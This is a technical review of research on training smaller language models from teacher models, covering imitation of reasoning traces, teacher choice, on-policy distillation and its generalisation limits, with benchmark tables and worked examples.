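The early fall seems to come more from unfinished answers than from lost knowledge. The tests cut replies off at 32,768 tokens. At step 20, the average reply had 27,300 tokens on MMLU-Pro and 28,300 on IFEval, up from 900 and 3,700 before training, so many replies probably hit the limit before they reached an answer. On one geometry problem, the student at step 40 derived an equation it couldn't solve, wrote several times that it was stuck, and ran out of tokens. At step 640 it made an arithmetic error on the same problem, but then solved it a different way, found that the results disagreed, and identified the mistake.

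The amount of training alone doesn't explain the lasting losses that Huan and colleagues found. Ren and colleagues' student was ahead of its base model on every test in the table by step 320, after training on about 82,000 solutions, counting repeats. That is only slightly more than Huan and colleagues' imitator was trained on. The learning rate and the number of repeats may matter more.

Recovery was least reliable in instruction following. IFEval scores ended slightly higher than they began for Qwen3-8B-Base (from 54.8 to 56.6) and Google's Gemma3-27B (from 36.2 to 38.5), but lower for InternLM2.5-20B (from 51.1 to 46.9) and IBM's Granite-4.1-8B (from 55.2 to 42.3). All of these students were plain pretrained models, which had less of this skill to lose than a finished chat model would. The training also made the three models tested for safety comply with more harmful requests.

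Yu and colleagues cite two other studies that found several passes over the training data important for reasoning SFT. They also cite Jin and colleagues, who saw the reverse pattern, in which scores outside the training data rose and then declined. Yu and colleagues suggest that the different tests might explain the difference. A developer who plans to follow SFT with RL may also want to stop early, because other groups found that early versions of a student gave RL a better starting point.

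### Repeating examples or adding new ones

A longer run gives the student more updates and more passes over each example. Ren and colleagues separated the two effects with two further runs of 640 steps that used smaller batches. The last row shows the one-pass run described above, which had only 80 steps.

| Examples | Passes | Steps | AIME24 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
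| 20,480 | 8 | 640 | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| About 2,500 | 8 | 640 | 61.7 | 51.7 | 59.9 | 63.4 |
| 20,480 | 1 | 640 | 48.0 | 45.4 | 46.8 | 59.8 |
| 20,480 | 1 | 80 | 44.3 | 42.2 | 44.6 | 54.3 |

The two middle runs processed the same number of solutions, but training on 2,500 examples eight times beat training on 20,000 once on every test shown. More updates without repetition helped only a little (last two rows). The top run did best, but it also processed eight times as many solutions as the runs below it, so we can't attribute its lead to the variety of its problems alone.

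Gekhman and colleagues found nearly the opposite with unfamiliar facts, where repeated passes caused the damage. Repetition may have been safe here because worked mathematics contains few facts that a 14-billion-parameter model doesn't know.

Sixteen passes over the training data did no harm when the learning rate shrank towards zero over the run, as it had in the main experiment. With a constant learning rate, some scores outside mathematics declined late in training. When Ren and colleagues also doubled the rate, scores fell broadly, even in mathematics, and replies grew longer again. With a constant rate, scores on several tests still fell early and then recovered, so the shrinking rate did not cause that pattern.

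Ren and colleagues also trained the base model by RL on the same problems for 640 steps. It scored 19.7 on AIME24 and 51.2 on GPQA, well below the imitator. They caution that the two methods used different amounts of computation and that RL depends heavily on how the reward is set up, so this result doesn't overturn the comparisons in which RL did better.

### What the traces contribute

To find out which part of the teacher's text helped, Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base on other sets of about 20,000 examples. One kept the teacher's final write-up of each solution but removed the reasoning trace before it. Another paired the same problems with human-written solutions from a public collection called NuminaMath, which are often short and sometimes skip steps. Two more used reasoning traces from other tasks, one from an arithmetic game called Countdown and one from programming problems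 solved by QwQ-32B.

| Training data | AIME24 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 14.7 | 37.5 | 41.8 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, full traces | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| Mathematics, traces removed | 17.0 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 71.7 |
| Mathematics, human solutions | 14.0 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 52.8 |
| Arithmetic game, full traces | 41.7 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 61.3 |
| Programming, full traces | 60.3 | 66.9 | 62.5 | 73.7 |

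In Countdown, the player combines a few numbers to reach a target. Given 4, 6 and 25 and a target of 94, a player might try 25 × 6 = 150 and (25 + 6) × 4 = 124, which are both too large, before finding 25 × 4 − 6. A trace of such a game consists mostly of trying something, checking the result and going back, and it contains no science, programming or mathematics beyond arithmetic. Training on 20,000 of these traces raised the student's AIME24 score from 14.7 to 41.7. The student can't have learned competition mathematics from the game, so it probably learned habits of searching and checking that let it make better use of mathematics it already knew.

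Learning to present answers properly can't account for the student's gain from the game in competition mathematics. The solutions in the set with the traces removed also end in a clearly marked answer, yet training on them raised the AIME24 score only to 17.0. On GPQA, however, they produced about half as much gain as the game did, so the evidence that checking and backtracking transfer is much stronger for mathematics than for science.

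The programming traces give the best example of success outside the imitated domain. They raised the AIME24 score almost 90% as much as the mathematics traces did. The mathematics traces raised the LiveCodeBench score 60% as much as the programming traces did.

Training on human solutions to the same mathematics problems did harm, most of all in programming. When Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on them, its LiveCodeBench score fell from 29.1 to 7.9. Its average reply on that benchmark grew from 1,500 tokens to 13,800, so it may never have finished many of the programs. Ren and colleagues blame the quality of the solutions. Unfamiliar wording may also have contributed, because the solutions that gave better results came from a Qwen model and the students were Qwen models too. Yu and colleagues describe a study by Chandra and colleagues that supports this reading. In it, models could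 learn more from solutions paraphrased by a language model than from human-made ones, even when the paraphrased solutions contained errors.

### Small students copy the length

Ren and colleagues repeated the main experiment with three smaller students from the same family. Each cell gives the score before and after eight passes through the mathematics traces.

| Student | AIME24 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA | IFEval | Tokens per GPQA reply |
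|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 5.7 → 5.0 | 9.1 → 7.0 | 14.3 → 9.4 | 35.0 → 33.7 | 3,800 → 28,200 |
| 4B | 11.0 → 30.7 | 20.6 → 24.4 | 14.6 → 37.9 | 49.2 → 47.7 | 12,700 → 18,800 |
| 8B | 12.0 → 47.7 | 29.1 → 31.0 | 37.5 → 48.5 | 54.8 → 56.6 | 1,200 → 14,000 |
| 14B | 14.7 → 66.0 | 37.5 → 55.1 | 41.8 → 63.3 | 64.2 → 68.9 | 1,000 → 9,000 |

The 1.7B student learned to write at length but gained nothing from it on these tests. On one number theory problem, it found the right candidates early, then wrote "Let me check 17, 53, 71" dozens of times until it ran out of tokens. The 14B student checked each candidate once, confirmed the result by another method and answered. The small student scored 9.4 on GPQA, far below the 25 expected from guessing among four options, which suggests that most of its replies never reached an answer. When the same model was trained on the solutions without traces,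 it wrote about 1,800 tokens per question and scored 27.1, close to chance.

The second dataset also changes how the middle rows should be interpreted. The 4B student scored 38.2 on GPQA when trained without traces and 37.9 when trained with them, so its large gain in science did not come from imitating the reasoning. The traces did help it on AIME24, where it scored 30.7 with them and 11.7 without. They added about three points to the 8B student's GPQA score and nothing to its LiveCodeBench score. Only the 14B student benefited greatly in both science and programming from imitating mathematical reasoning.

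InternLM2.5-20B is larger than any of these students but weaker at mathematics, and the arithmetic game raised its AIME24 score only from 1.7 to 2.3. Ren and colleagues conclude that habits of search and checking help only a model that already knows enough about the subject.

### Matching the difficulty to the student

The year before, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, had found a similar limit by varying the teacher. They trained ten students on solutions to 7,500 mathematics problems, comparing long reasoning traces with short worked solutions, and a 72B teacher with a 3B one. These are the Qwen2.5 students' average scores on five mathematics tests:

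| Student | Long traces | Short solutions | 72B teacher | 3B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| 1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| 3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| 7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| 14B | 59.2 | 54.3 | 52.9 | 49.9 |
| 32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |

Students of up to 3B parameters did better with short solutions, and larger ones did better with long traces. Teacher size mattered less for the small students. The 3B teacher was clearly better only for the 0.5B student, and the two teachers were level for the 3B student. The 3B student scored highest, at 45.9, when trained on one part long traces to four parts short solutions. The gap between long traces and short solutions was also smaller for a 1.5B model specialised in mathematics than for a general one, which again suggests that knowledge of the subject matters as well as size.

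Some of the long traces' disadvantage could be the temporary fall that Ren and colleagues later described. The smaller students made only two passes through the data, at the low learning rate that produced the worst losses in Ren and colleagues' one-pass test. But their 1.7B student still gained nothing in mathematics after eight passes at a higher rate, so longer training is unlikely to remove the problem for the smallest models.

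*Beyond Imitation* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether students can complete a teacher's partial solutions. Students were given the first 25%, 50% or 75% of each of 1,000 correct solutions and had to write the rest. A 0.6B Qwen3 model reached the right answer 71.0% of the time, a 1.7B model 85.5% and a 4B model 91.9%. On the solutions that the smallest model found hardest to continue, success rose from 48.0% at 0.6B to 84.8% at 4B. Training students to match the teacher's probabilities as well as its text raised the olympiad mathematics score of the 0.6B student, which had the widest gap to the teacher, by 4.3 points, but did not raise the 4B student's score.

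### Why the strongest model is often not the best teacher

A better model can be a worse teacher for larger students too. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31,600 answers from each of several teachers. The student trained on answers from QwQ-32B scored higher than the one trained on answers from DeepSeek-R1, by an average of 1.9 points when the questions were about programming and 2.6 when they were about mathematics. Yet R1 outscores QwQ-32B by 8 points on GPQA and by 23 on JEEBench, a test based on India's engineering entrance exam. Guha, Marten and colleagues did not explain the result.

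Guha and colleagues also found that asking the teacher for 16 answers to each question worked about as well as collecting more questions, and that discarding answers likely to be wrong brought no significant benefit. Hou and colleagues' results with wrong attempts are consistent with the second finding. Guha and colleagues used 1.2 million answers from QwQ-32B to train OpenThinker3-7B, which beat DeepSeek's own 7B student of R1 by an average of 12.4 points on twelve tests. Training brought no gain on a few tests, including the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, where the model's score fell from 12.7 before this training to 10.2 after it.

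Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, compared every combination of 11 teachers and five students, using 5,000 mathematics problems. The scores below are averages on four mathematics tests, for eight of the teachers with the largest and smallest students.

| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Qwen3-14B student | Qwen2.5-3B student |
|---|---|---|---|
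| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 92.3 | 77.2 | 31.2 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 91.2 | 71.8 | 26.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (671B) | 91.1 | 77.1 | 29.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.3 | 66.7 | 22.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 87.3 | 76.8 | 33.3 |
| QwQ-32B | 85.2 | 77.4 | 33.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.5 | 74.6 | 34.2 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus (14B) | 72.7 | 54.1 | 18.2 |

A 4B teacher did as well as the 671B DeepSeek-R1 with the larger student and better with the smaller one. Across all 11 teachers, the rank correlation between a teacher's own score and its student's was about 0.5 for the 14B student and about zero for the 3B student, the smallest. It was about 0.3 for Llama-3.1-8B, which scored lowest of the five students with every teacher. A teacher's own score is therefore at best a weak predictor of its student's score.

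Yang and colleagues propose that good training text is new to the student without being alien to it. For each token in a trace, they look at the probability the student gives it and at its rank among all the tokens the student might have written. They then divide the average rank by the average surprisal, which is −log p. Three single tokens show how the ratio behaves:

- A token with probability 0.5 that ranks first has a ratio of 1 ÷ 0.69 = 1.4. The student would probably have written it anyway.
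- A token with probability 0.1 that ranks second has a ratio of 2 ÷ 2.3 = 0.9. It is unexpected but plausible.
- A token with probability 0.001 that ranks fortieth has a ratio of 40 ÷ 6.9 = 5.8. It is unlike anything the student would write.

As predicted, teachers with lower ratios tended to produce better students. The rank correlation between the ratio and the trained students' scores averaged 0.86 in absolute value. Familiarity alone predicted the scores less well. For example, Qwen2.5-7B found traces from Magistral-Small less surprising than those from Qwen3-8B, but it scored 47.6 after training on the Magistral-Small traces and 52.0 after training on the Qwen3-8B traces.

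The way a teacher reasons could also matter. Yu and colleagues cite an experiment in which students learned more from traces that moved steadily towards an answer than from traces that kept branching off. This seems to conflict with the idea that students benefit from learning to backtrack, but Ren and colleagues' counts suggest that part of the skill is not backtracking too often. In their student's wrong answers on GPQA, phrases that signal backtracking fell from about 26 per 1,000 tokens at step 40 to 10 at step 640, while its score rose.

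#### Agents

Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Data Recipes for Agentic Models*, compared teachers for training agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer over many turns. They trained Qwen3-8B on records of each teacher completing tasks, and also found that the model with the best benchmark scores is not necessarily the best teacher.

The choice of training tasks made more difference than any other variable tested, and models trained on a narrow range of tasks gained a narrow range of skills. A model trained on software repairs scored 32.3 on a test of fixing bugs and 6.4 on a test of general terminal work. Training on questions from a computer-help forum gave scores of 13.3 and 10.9 on the same two tests, and training on a mix of the four best sources gave 29.3 and 8.2.

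Raoof and colleagues then trained Qwen3-32B on 100,000 records from a wide range of tasks. Its average score on five tests held out during development rose from 24.6 to 46.7. The largest gains were on a test using medical records, from 6.8 to 47.8, and a test of financial research, from 9.3 to 44.0. These low starting scores suggest that the model had trouble working as an agent before this training, so much of the improvement may come from learning to operate the tools, a skill that would carry over from one subject to another.

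#### The best teacher outside the imitated domain

Yang and colleagues tested their students only in mathematics, the subject the students had imitated, and the best teacher for mathematics may not be the best for other subjects. In Guha and colleagues' experiment with mathematics questions, the student of QwQ-32B scored higher than the student of R1 in mathematics (71.6 to 64.8) and science (53.2 to 46.7), but lower in programming (10.9 to 14.9). Both students had become worse at programming, since the model averages about 17 on the same tests before imitation training.

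Ren and colleagues' results for Qwen3-8B-Base show a similar split. Trained on Qwen3-32B's answers to mathematics problems, the student scored 47.7 on AIME24 and 31.0 on LiveCodeBench. Trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers to the same problems, it scored 40.0 and 42.1. The AIME24 difference comes from only 30 problems, but LiveCodeBench has 511, and a gap of 11 points there is too large for the choice of problems to explain. A developer who picked the teacher by mathematics scores would have chosen Qwen3-32B and given up most of the improvement in programming.

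## Experiments in which the student writes and the teacher scores

In the imitation experiments so far, the student trained on text it had not written. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher scores each token. This method should help if students fail outside the imitated domain because they trained only on their teacher's text.

### One round of training

The student samples a response to a prompt. The teacher then computes the probability it would have assigned to each token, given the same preceding text. Training lowers the student's probability for tokens to which it assigns a higher probability than the teacher does, and raises it for tokens where the teacher's is higher. The updated student writes new responses, and the cycle repeats.

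The quantity that training reduces is a KL divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities, P, is from another, Q:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(c) × log(P(c) ÷ Q(c))

The sum runs over every token c that could come next. Swapping P and Q changes the result. With the student's probabilities first, it is called the *reverse KL*, and most recent work on this method minimises it:

loss = average over the student's responses of Σₜ KL(student at t ‖ teacher at t)

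Here "at t" means the probabilities for the t-th token, given the prompt and the student's own earlier tokens.

In this example, the student is answering the earlier question about the capital of Tanzania and has written "It is" so far. The table combines all the less likely continuations into one token.

| Next token | Student | Teacher | log(student ÷ teacher) | Multiplied by student's probability |
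|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dar es Salaam | 0.70 | 0.12 | 1.76 | 1.23 |
| Dodoma | 0.25 | 0.85 | −1.22 | −0.31 |
| Anything else | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.51 | 0.03 |
| Reverse KL | | | | 0.95 |

If training moves the student's probabilities to 0.30, 0.65 and 0.05, the reverse KL falls to 0.13. Developers often score only the token the student wrote instead of computing the full sum. "Dar es Salaam" would score −1.76 and become less probable, while "Dodoma" would score +1.22 and become more probable. Over many samples, the average score is the negative of the reverse KL.

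SFT on a teacher's text amounts to minimising the *forward KL*, KL(teacher ‖ student), which penalises a student for giving low probability to anything the teacher might write. The reverse KL instead penalises a student for writing what the teacher would not. A small student may be unable to match everything its teacher does, so the reverse KL lets it concentrate on part of the teacher's behaviour, though its answers are then less varied.

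#### Mistakes and access

The student trains on its own text, which includes its mistakes and whatever follows them. DAgger applied the same remedy for compounding error to driving and games. Thinking Machines, an AI company, published an example in which a 4-billion-parameter student treated a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic. The teacher gave poor scores to the tokens that began the wrong line of reasoning, but it did not penalise the wrong final answer, because that answer was entirely predictable from the text before it. Scoring each token therefore shows where the student departed from the teacher, which a single mark for the whole answer cannot do.

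The method needs more access than ordinary imitation. The teacher must supply probabilities for text it did not write, and commercial providers normally hide those probabilities. The two models should also divide text into the same tokens. The experiments below show what an imitator with this access might gain.

### Origin and revival

Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues introduced the method for language models in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023). They trained students of 77 million to 800 million parameters with a teacher of about 3 billion, all from Google's T5 family. In these local imitations, the students' average gains over their starting scores were 2.1 times those from older distillation methods for summarising, 1.7 times for translation and 1.9 times for arithmetic. When they used the method to teach general instruction following, scores on held-out tests rose by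 two points on BIG-Bench Hard and one point on MMLU.

Interest revived in October 2025 with Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, which built on work by Alibaba's Qwen team. Thinking Machines first trained Qwen3-8B-Base by SFT on teacher-written answers to 400,000 prompts, which brought it to 60% on AIME24. On-policy distillation then raised it to 70% with about 77,000 prompts. Thinking Machines extrapolated that SFT would have needed about 2 million prompts and 9 to 30 times as much compute to reach 70%. For on-policy distillation, they used Qwen3-8B as the teacher, which comes from the same base model as the student, because it worked slightly better than the larger Qwen3-32B.

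Two further experiments concern what happens outside the training prompts. In the first, Thinking Machines trained a model by RL on mathematics, then used it to teach a fresh copy of its base model from a single problem, a calculus limit. After 5,120 attempts, the student roughly matched its teacher on AIME24. It can't have learned competition mathematics from that one problem, so the teacher's scores must have conveyed a general way of working.

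The second experiment tried to reverse forgetting. After training on a mixture of company documents and chat, Qwen3-8B answered 36% of questions about the documents, up from 18%, but its score on IFEval, which tests instruction following, fell from 85% to 79%. Thinking Machines then used the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher on general chat prompts. The IFEval score recovered to 83%, and the score on the document questions rose to 41%.

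Writing its own text may not be what protects the student from forgetting. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) separately varied who wrote the text, the direction of the KL divergence and the learning rate. The learning rate determined how much the student forgot, and the direction of the KL had a clearer effect on performance than who wrote the text. Forward KL worked well whoever wrote the text, but reverse KL worked better on the student's text.

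### Teachers that can't solve the problem

Li, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Every Coin Has Two Sides*, tested how far the benefits of on-policy distillation spread. Most of their students were the 1.5-billion- and 7-billion-parameter models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's reasoning traces.

They first asked whether the teacher must be able to solve the training problems. They had the teacher try each problem four times, then built three sets of 25,000 problems. One contained only problems the teacher solved every time, another only problems it never solved, and the third a random selection. For every pair of models tested, the student reached nearly the same accuracy on six mathematics tests whichever set it trained on. Four failures don't prove that the teacher can't solve a problem, but the students clearly didn't depend on the teacher reaching correct answers.

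Changing the source of the problems had only a modest effect. Training on the school problems in GSM8K, or on the hardest part of a much more difficult collection, still produced over 80% of the gain from the usual mixed set. Li and colleagues conclude that the method transfers a teacher's way of reasoning rather than its answers to particular problems. This fits Thinking Machines' single-problem experiment and Hou and colleagues' success with SFT on mostly wrong solutions.

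### Same-origin and cross-origin teachers

The choice of teacher mattered much more than the difficulty of the problems. Li and colleagues gave each student a same-origin teacher, made by further training the student's own starting model, and a cross-origin one. The 7B student's teachers were Polaris-7B (same-origin) and Light-R1-14B (cross-origin), and Light-R1-14B scored clearly higher in mathematics. All the training problems were in English, but the tests also included Chinese problems and chains of problems in which one answer feeds into the next.

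With Polaris-7B as its teacher, the student came close to the teacher's level on all of these. With Light-R1-14B, a better teacher, it ended up much weaker and barely improved on the chained problems. The 1.5B student also learned far more from JustRL-1.5B, which has the same origin as the student, than from the larger Polaris-7B.

Same-origin and cross-origin students also differed in how well their training carried over to other subjects. After same-origin training on mathematics prompts alone, both students approached their teachers' scores on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, and adding programming prompts helped little. Cross-origin students did substantially better in programming if they had trained on programming prompts. When JustRL-1.5B taught the 1.5B student using only science and instruction-following prompts, the student's average on five mathematics tests still rose from 8.8%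 to 17.5%. The teacher's listed average was 19.3%, which would mean the student closed about 83% of the gap. That share is uncertain because the teacher and the student it taught on mathematics prompts have identical listed scores on all five tests, so one row may be a copy of the other.

A same-origin teacher can also make its student worse. JustRL-1.5B was worse at science than the 1.5B student, and training with it lowered the student's GPQA score below its starting point, whether the prompts were about mathematics or science. This complicates the common industrial practice of having several specialised teachers each score the student on their own subject. When Li and colleagues used Light-R1-14B for mathematics prompts and Polaris-7B for the rest, giving the mathematics teacher a larger share of the prompts made the student worse at mathematics. Polaris-7B was also strong at mathematics,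 and the student learned more mathematics from its scores on other subjects than from Light-R1-14B's scores on mathematics.

These comparisons don't fully isolate the effect of origin, because the cross-origin teachers were also larger than the students. The teachers and students were also still related, since Light-R1-14B and the 7B student both descend from Qwen2.5 models that DeepSeek trained on R1's traces. A rival company's model would probably differ more from the student, so the results may understate the difficulty of learning from one.

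#### Tokens the student never writes

Li and colleagues compared the 16 most probable next tokens of each teacher and student. The overlap started higher for same-origin pairs and rose during training, while for cross-origin pairs it stayed flat or fell. Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers*, explain why overlap might matter. When the student writes a token to which it gives probability p, a small update changes that probability by an amount between

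η × |A| × p(1 − p)²  and twice that amount,

where η is the learning rate and A is the token's score. Suppose the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.9. If the student gives it 0.5, then A is 0.59 and the lower figure is 0.073η. If the student gives it 0.001, then A is much larger, at 6.8, but the lower figure is only 0.007η. The student also writes this token 500 times less often, so it hardly ever gets the chance to learn it.

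This calculation treats each position in the text separately, but in a real model all positions share the same parameters. Zhang and colleagues found that a token's probability moved in the direction of its score only about half the time. Mismatched tokens could dominate an update and disturb what the student was learning elsewhere.

In one run, the student and teacher used different tokens to mark the end of a reply. The student learned to stop using its own marker but never learned the teacher's, so its replies grew longer and more repetitive. The overlap between the two models stayed high because the teacher also tended to repeat itself when continuing the student's repetitive text. DAgger assumes that the expert acts correctly even after the student's mistakes, which may not hold for a language model. Giving both models the same end marker removed the problem.

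SFT on the teacher's answers before on-policy distillation can help because it raises the probability of tokens that the student would otherwise never write. A developer might use SFT to introduce unfamiliar steps, then on-policy distillation to teach the student when to use them.

### Harder problems

A less favourable picture comes from Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*. Their cleanest experiment used a 100-million-parameter model trained from scratch on synthetic arithmetic problems that took 2 to 10 operations to solve. They trained one copy by RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations, and that copy then taught another copy on the same range. This is the share of the gap that the student closed:

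| Operations needed | Role in training | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| 2–10 | Original training of both models | 96–104% |
| 11–14 | RL and distillation | 93–96% |
| 15–17 | None | 76–86% |

Although the student and its teacher had the same origin, the student did less well than its teacher on problems longer than any in its training. It still closed about four fifths of the gap on those problems, so it had learned much more than a surface pattern.

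Wang and colleagues next used the released version of Qwen3-8B, which was already a capable reasoning model. They made three teachers from it by RL, each on a different mathematics collection: GSM8K, the harder MATH and a set of competition problems called DAPO. They then used each teacher to train a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B on the same collection that teacher had used. In a second experiment, Qwen3-32B taught Qwen3-8B on each collection. The table gives averages over the three collections.

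| Teacher | Student's in-distribution score, as % of teacher's | Student's change from base, out of distribution |
|---|---|---|
| RL-trained copies of Qwen3-8B | 97.10% | −10.78% (8.56 points) |
| Qwen3-32B | 99.34% | −3.73% (2.96 points) |

The second result is more surprising, because Qwen3-32B was generally better than the student on the tests where the student lost ground.

#### How the tests were grouped

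The definition of "out of distribution" weakens both results. Wang and colleagues counted a test as in-distribution if all three RL-trained teachers kept more than 97% of Qwen3-8B's score on it. GSM8K and MATH500 met this criterion, but the competition tests AMC23, AIME24 and AIME25 did not. On each out-of-distribution test, therefore, at least one teacher scored at least 3% lower than Qwen3-8B, and a student that copies such a teacher well should score lower too. The students' scores fell less than those of their teachers, which dropped by 11.43 points on average.

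The grouping also doesn't depend on what a student was trained on. AIME counts as out of distribution for a student trained on DAPO, although both contain competition mathematics problems. Wang and colleagues describe the grouping as a proxy and point to the synthetic study, where they fixed the ranges in advance, as independent support.

The circularity is less direct for Qwen3-32B, since its own scores played no part in the grouping. But all the comparisons use the same scores for the untrained Qwen3-8B. If that model scored well by chance on the AIME tests, which have only 30 problems each, those tests would be more likely to enter the group, and every later student would appear to have got worse. This could explain part of a three-point fall. Wang and colleagues did not repeat the training runs to measure chance variation.

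The 99.34% is the student's score divided by the teacher's, so it is weak evidence of how much the student learned.

### Skills taught separately

Wang and colleagues tested whether a student taught two skills separately can then use them together, using three pairs of skills. The teachers were Qwen models, mostly with 30 billion parameters, and each scored the student's responses to prompts for one or both skills. One of the tests, SWE-bench Verified, requires a model to repair real software, and the others require mathematics or an understanding of code within long documents.

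| Skills taught | Combined test | Before | After | Best teacher | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming and tool use | SWE-bench Verified | 6.6 | 8.1 | 9.8 | 44% |
| Mathematics and long documents | GSM-Infinite and DocMath, average | 53.1 | 55.2 | 72.9 | 10% |
| Programming and long documents | LongBench-v2 Code | 44.0 | 44.0 | 58.0 | 0% |

(The teachers' average of 72.9 follows from the reported shortfall of 24.34%.)

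The students finished 18% to 24% below the best teachers on the combined tests, despite improving on most tests of the separate skills. In the last row, for example, the student gained 13 points on long documents and almost four on a programming test. In the second row, however, the DocMath score clearly improved, from 55.4 to 60.6, while GSM-Infinite slipped from 50.9 to 49.8.

The last row is the weakest evidence. All the scores on LongBench-v2 Code are multiples of two, which suggests a test of 50 questions. Students taught only programming or only long documents scored 42 and 40, one or two questions behind the student taught both. That student was about seven questions behind the best teacher. These teachers were already good at the combined tasks before the experiment began. A student might combine its two new skills well and still fall short because it learned only part of each.

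A small arithmetic experiment separates these possibilities better. Wang and colleagues taught one model an operation A and another an operation B. The teachers were only 1% to 2% accurate on problems that required one operation after the other. A student trained by on-policy distillation from both teachers got 78% right when the order was AB and 74% when it was BA, though its training included some examples that joined A or B to other, familiar operations. A model trained by RL on both skills got 93% and 90%. Students can therefore combine separately taught skills that none of their teachers can combine, at least in simple arithmetic, but RL worked better here than on-policy distillation.

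### Remedies

Wang and colleagues tried three ways to reduce the losses outside the training problems, the simplest of which was to broaden the training data. When they replaced 10% of the GSM8K prompts with problems from OpenR1, a more advanced mathematics collection, and kept Qwen3-32B as the teacher, the student beat the original Qwen3-8B on all five mathematics tests. It matched its teacher on both AIME tests and beat it on AMC23, by 100 to 95. In these AIME results, a problem counts as solved if any of eight attempts succeeds, while the main results average over the attempts, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable. The added problems also made the training data more like the tests, so the gain is better evidence that covering the target domain helps than that the student can generalise beyond the domain it trained on.

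Another remedy was to mix in programming prompts on which the original Qwen3-8B acted as teacher, to keep the student close to its earlier behaviour. This resembles the recovery experiment by Thinking Machines, but it took place during training. It improved five of eight out-of-distribution scores for the student trained with the GSM8K teacher. AIME25 rose from 60.8 to 67.5, compared with 65.8 for the original model, while GSM8K fell by only 0.18 points. This is a more convincing repair than the broader data because the added prompts contained no mathematics problems.

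The third method edited the student's weights after training. It compared how the attention weights of the student and its RL-trained teacher had changed during training, then suppressed changes in the student that were thought to harm its other abilities. This raised the student's AIME25 score to 65.0, still slightly below the original model's.

### How far the results conflict

Differences in the teachers' abilities explain much of the apparent conflict. Li and colleagues found that a student moves towards a same-origin teacher's level across many subjects. Their teachers were mostly stronger than their students, so the students usually improved. The RL-trained teachers of Wang and colleagues had become worse at competition mathematics, and their students' scores fell about three quarters of the way to the teachers' level. The fall in science under JustRL-1.5B happened for the same reason.

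The results with Qwen3-32B are also compatible. Li and colleagues used it to teach an SFT version of Qwen3-8B-Base and found clear gains in mathematics, including Chinese and chained problems, but almost none in programming. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the student nearly matched the teacher on easier mathematics but showed a small loss on harder problems. In both cases, the student did not gain all of the stronger cross-origin teacher's advantage.

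The two studies had different results with easy training problems. For Li and colleagues, GSM8K alone was enough for most of the gain on tests that included AIME, but for Wang and colleagues it led to losses on AIME. Differences between the students may explain part of this. The original Qwen3-8B scored 65.8% on AIME25, whereas the 1.5B and 7B students of Li and colleagues reached only about 30% and 43% even after training with cross-origin teachers, so they had more to gain. Wang and colleagues also cut off practice responses at 8,192 tokens for GSM8K, while Li and colleagues allowed these students up to about 96,000. A student that practises only short solutions gets no feedback on the long ones that hard problems need. The learning rate is an unlikely explanation, since Wang and colleagues used one ten times lower, which should have reduced forgetting.

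Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) found evidence in *Beyond Prompt Count* that the effect of the prompts depends on the pair of models. They trained Qwen3-4B on 48 prompts with a 30-billion-parameter cross-origin teacher. The student averaged 42.8 on competition tests when the prompts were difficult mathematics problems, but 31.1 when they were GSM8K problems. Most of the difference remained when the GSM8K student trained for longer, until both students had processed about the same number of tokens. In a same-origin pair, by contrast, the student reached 44.7 with a single mathematics prompt, compared with 46.8 with 3,840 prompts.

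In one of their same-origin comparisons, though, the subject of the prompts did matter. When an RL-trained mathematics teacher scored Qwen3-4B's responses to 48 mathematics prompts, the student reached 46.5 in mathematics, but with 48 programming prompts it reached only 30.9. The teacher's mathematical skill did not carry over from programming text in this case, perhaps because there were so few prompts.

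A student that does poorly after training on narrow prompts can mostly recover by training on harder problems. Wang, Lyu and colleagues trained the Qwen3-4B student from the GSM8K run for 15 more updates, either on GSM8K or on the harder problems. Switching to the harder problems gave an average score eight points higher across mathematics, science and programming, close to that of a student trained on them from the start.

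## Studies of what the student takes over from its teacher

Benchmark scores can show that a student got worse, but not why. Other studies examine which of the teacher's behaviors students copied and whether those behaviors explain the failures.

### An unfamiliar way of reasoning

Imitation may push a student into a style of reasoning that its earlier training did not cover. Researchers tested this in 2026 by training students on other models' answers to ordinary chat requests, mostly with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that adjusts only a small set of added parameters. They then tested each student on 200 problems from each of four benchmarks. The students mostly kept their scores on instruction following (IFEval) and knowledge (MMLU). Some did much worse on MATH-500 and a set of olympiad problems, and within MATH-500, scores fell most on the harder problems. Removing the few mathematics questions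 from the chat data made no difference.

An MMLU answer took a single token, while an olympiad problem needs a long chain of step-by-step reasoning, so the training seems to have disrupted the students' reasoning more than their knowledge.

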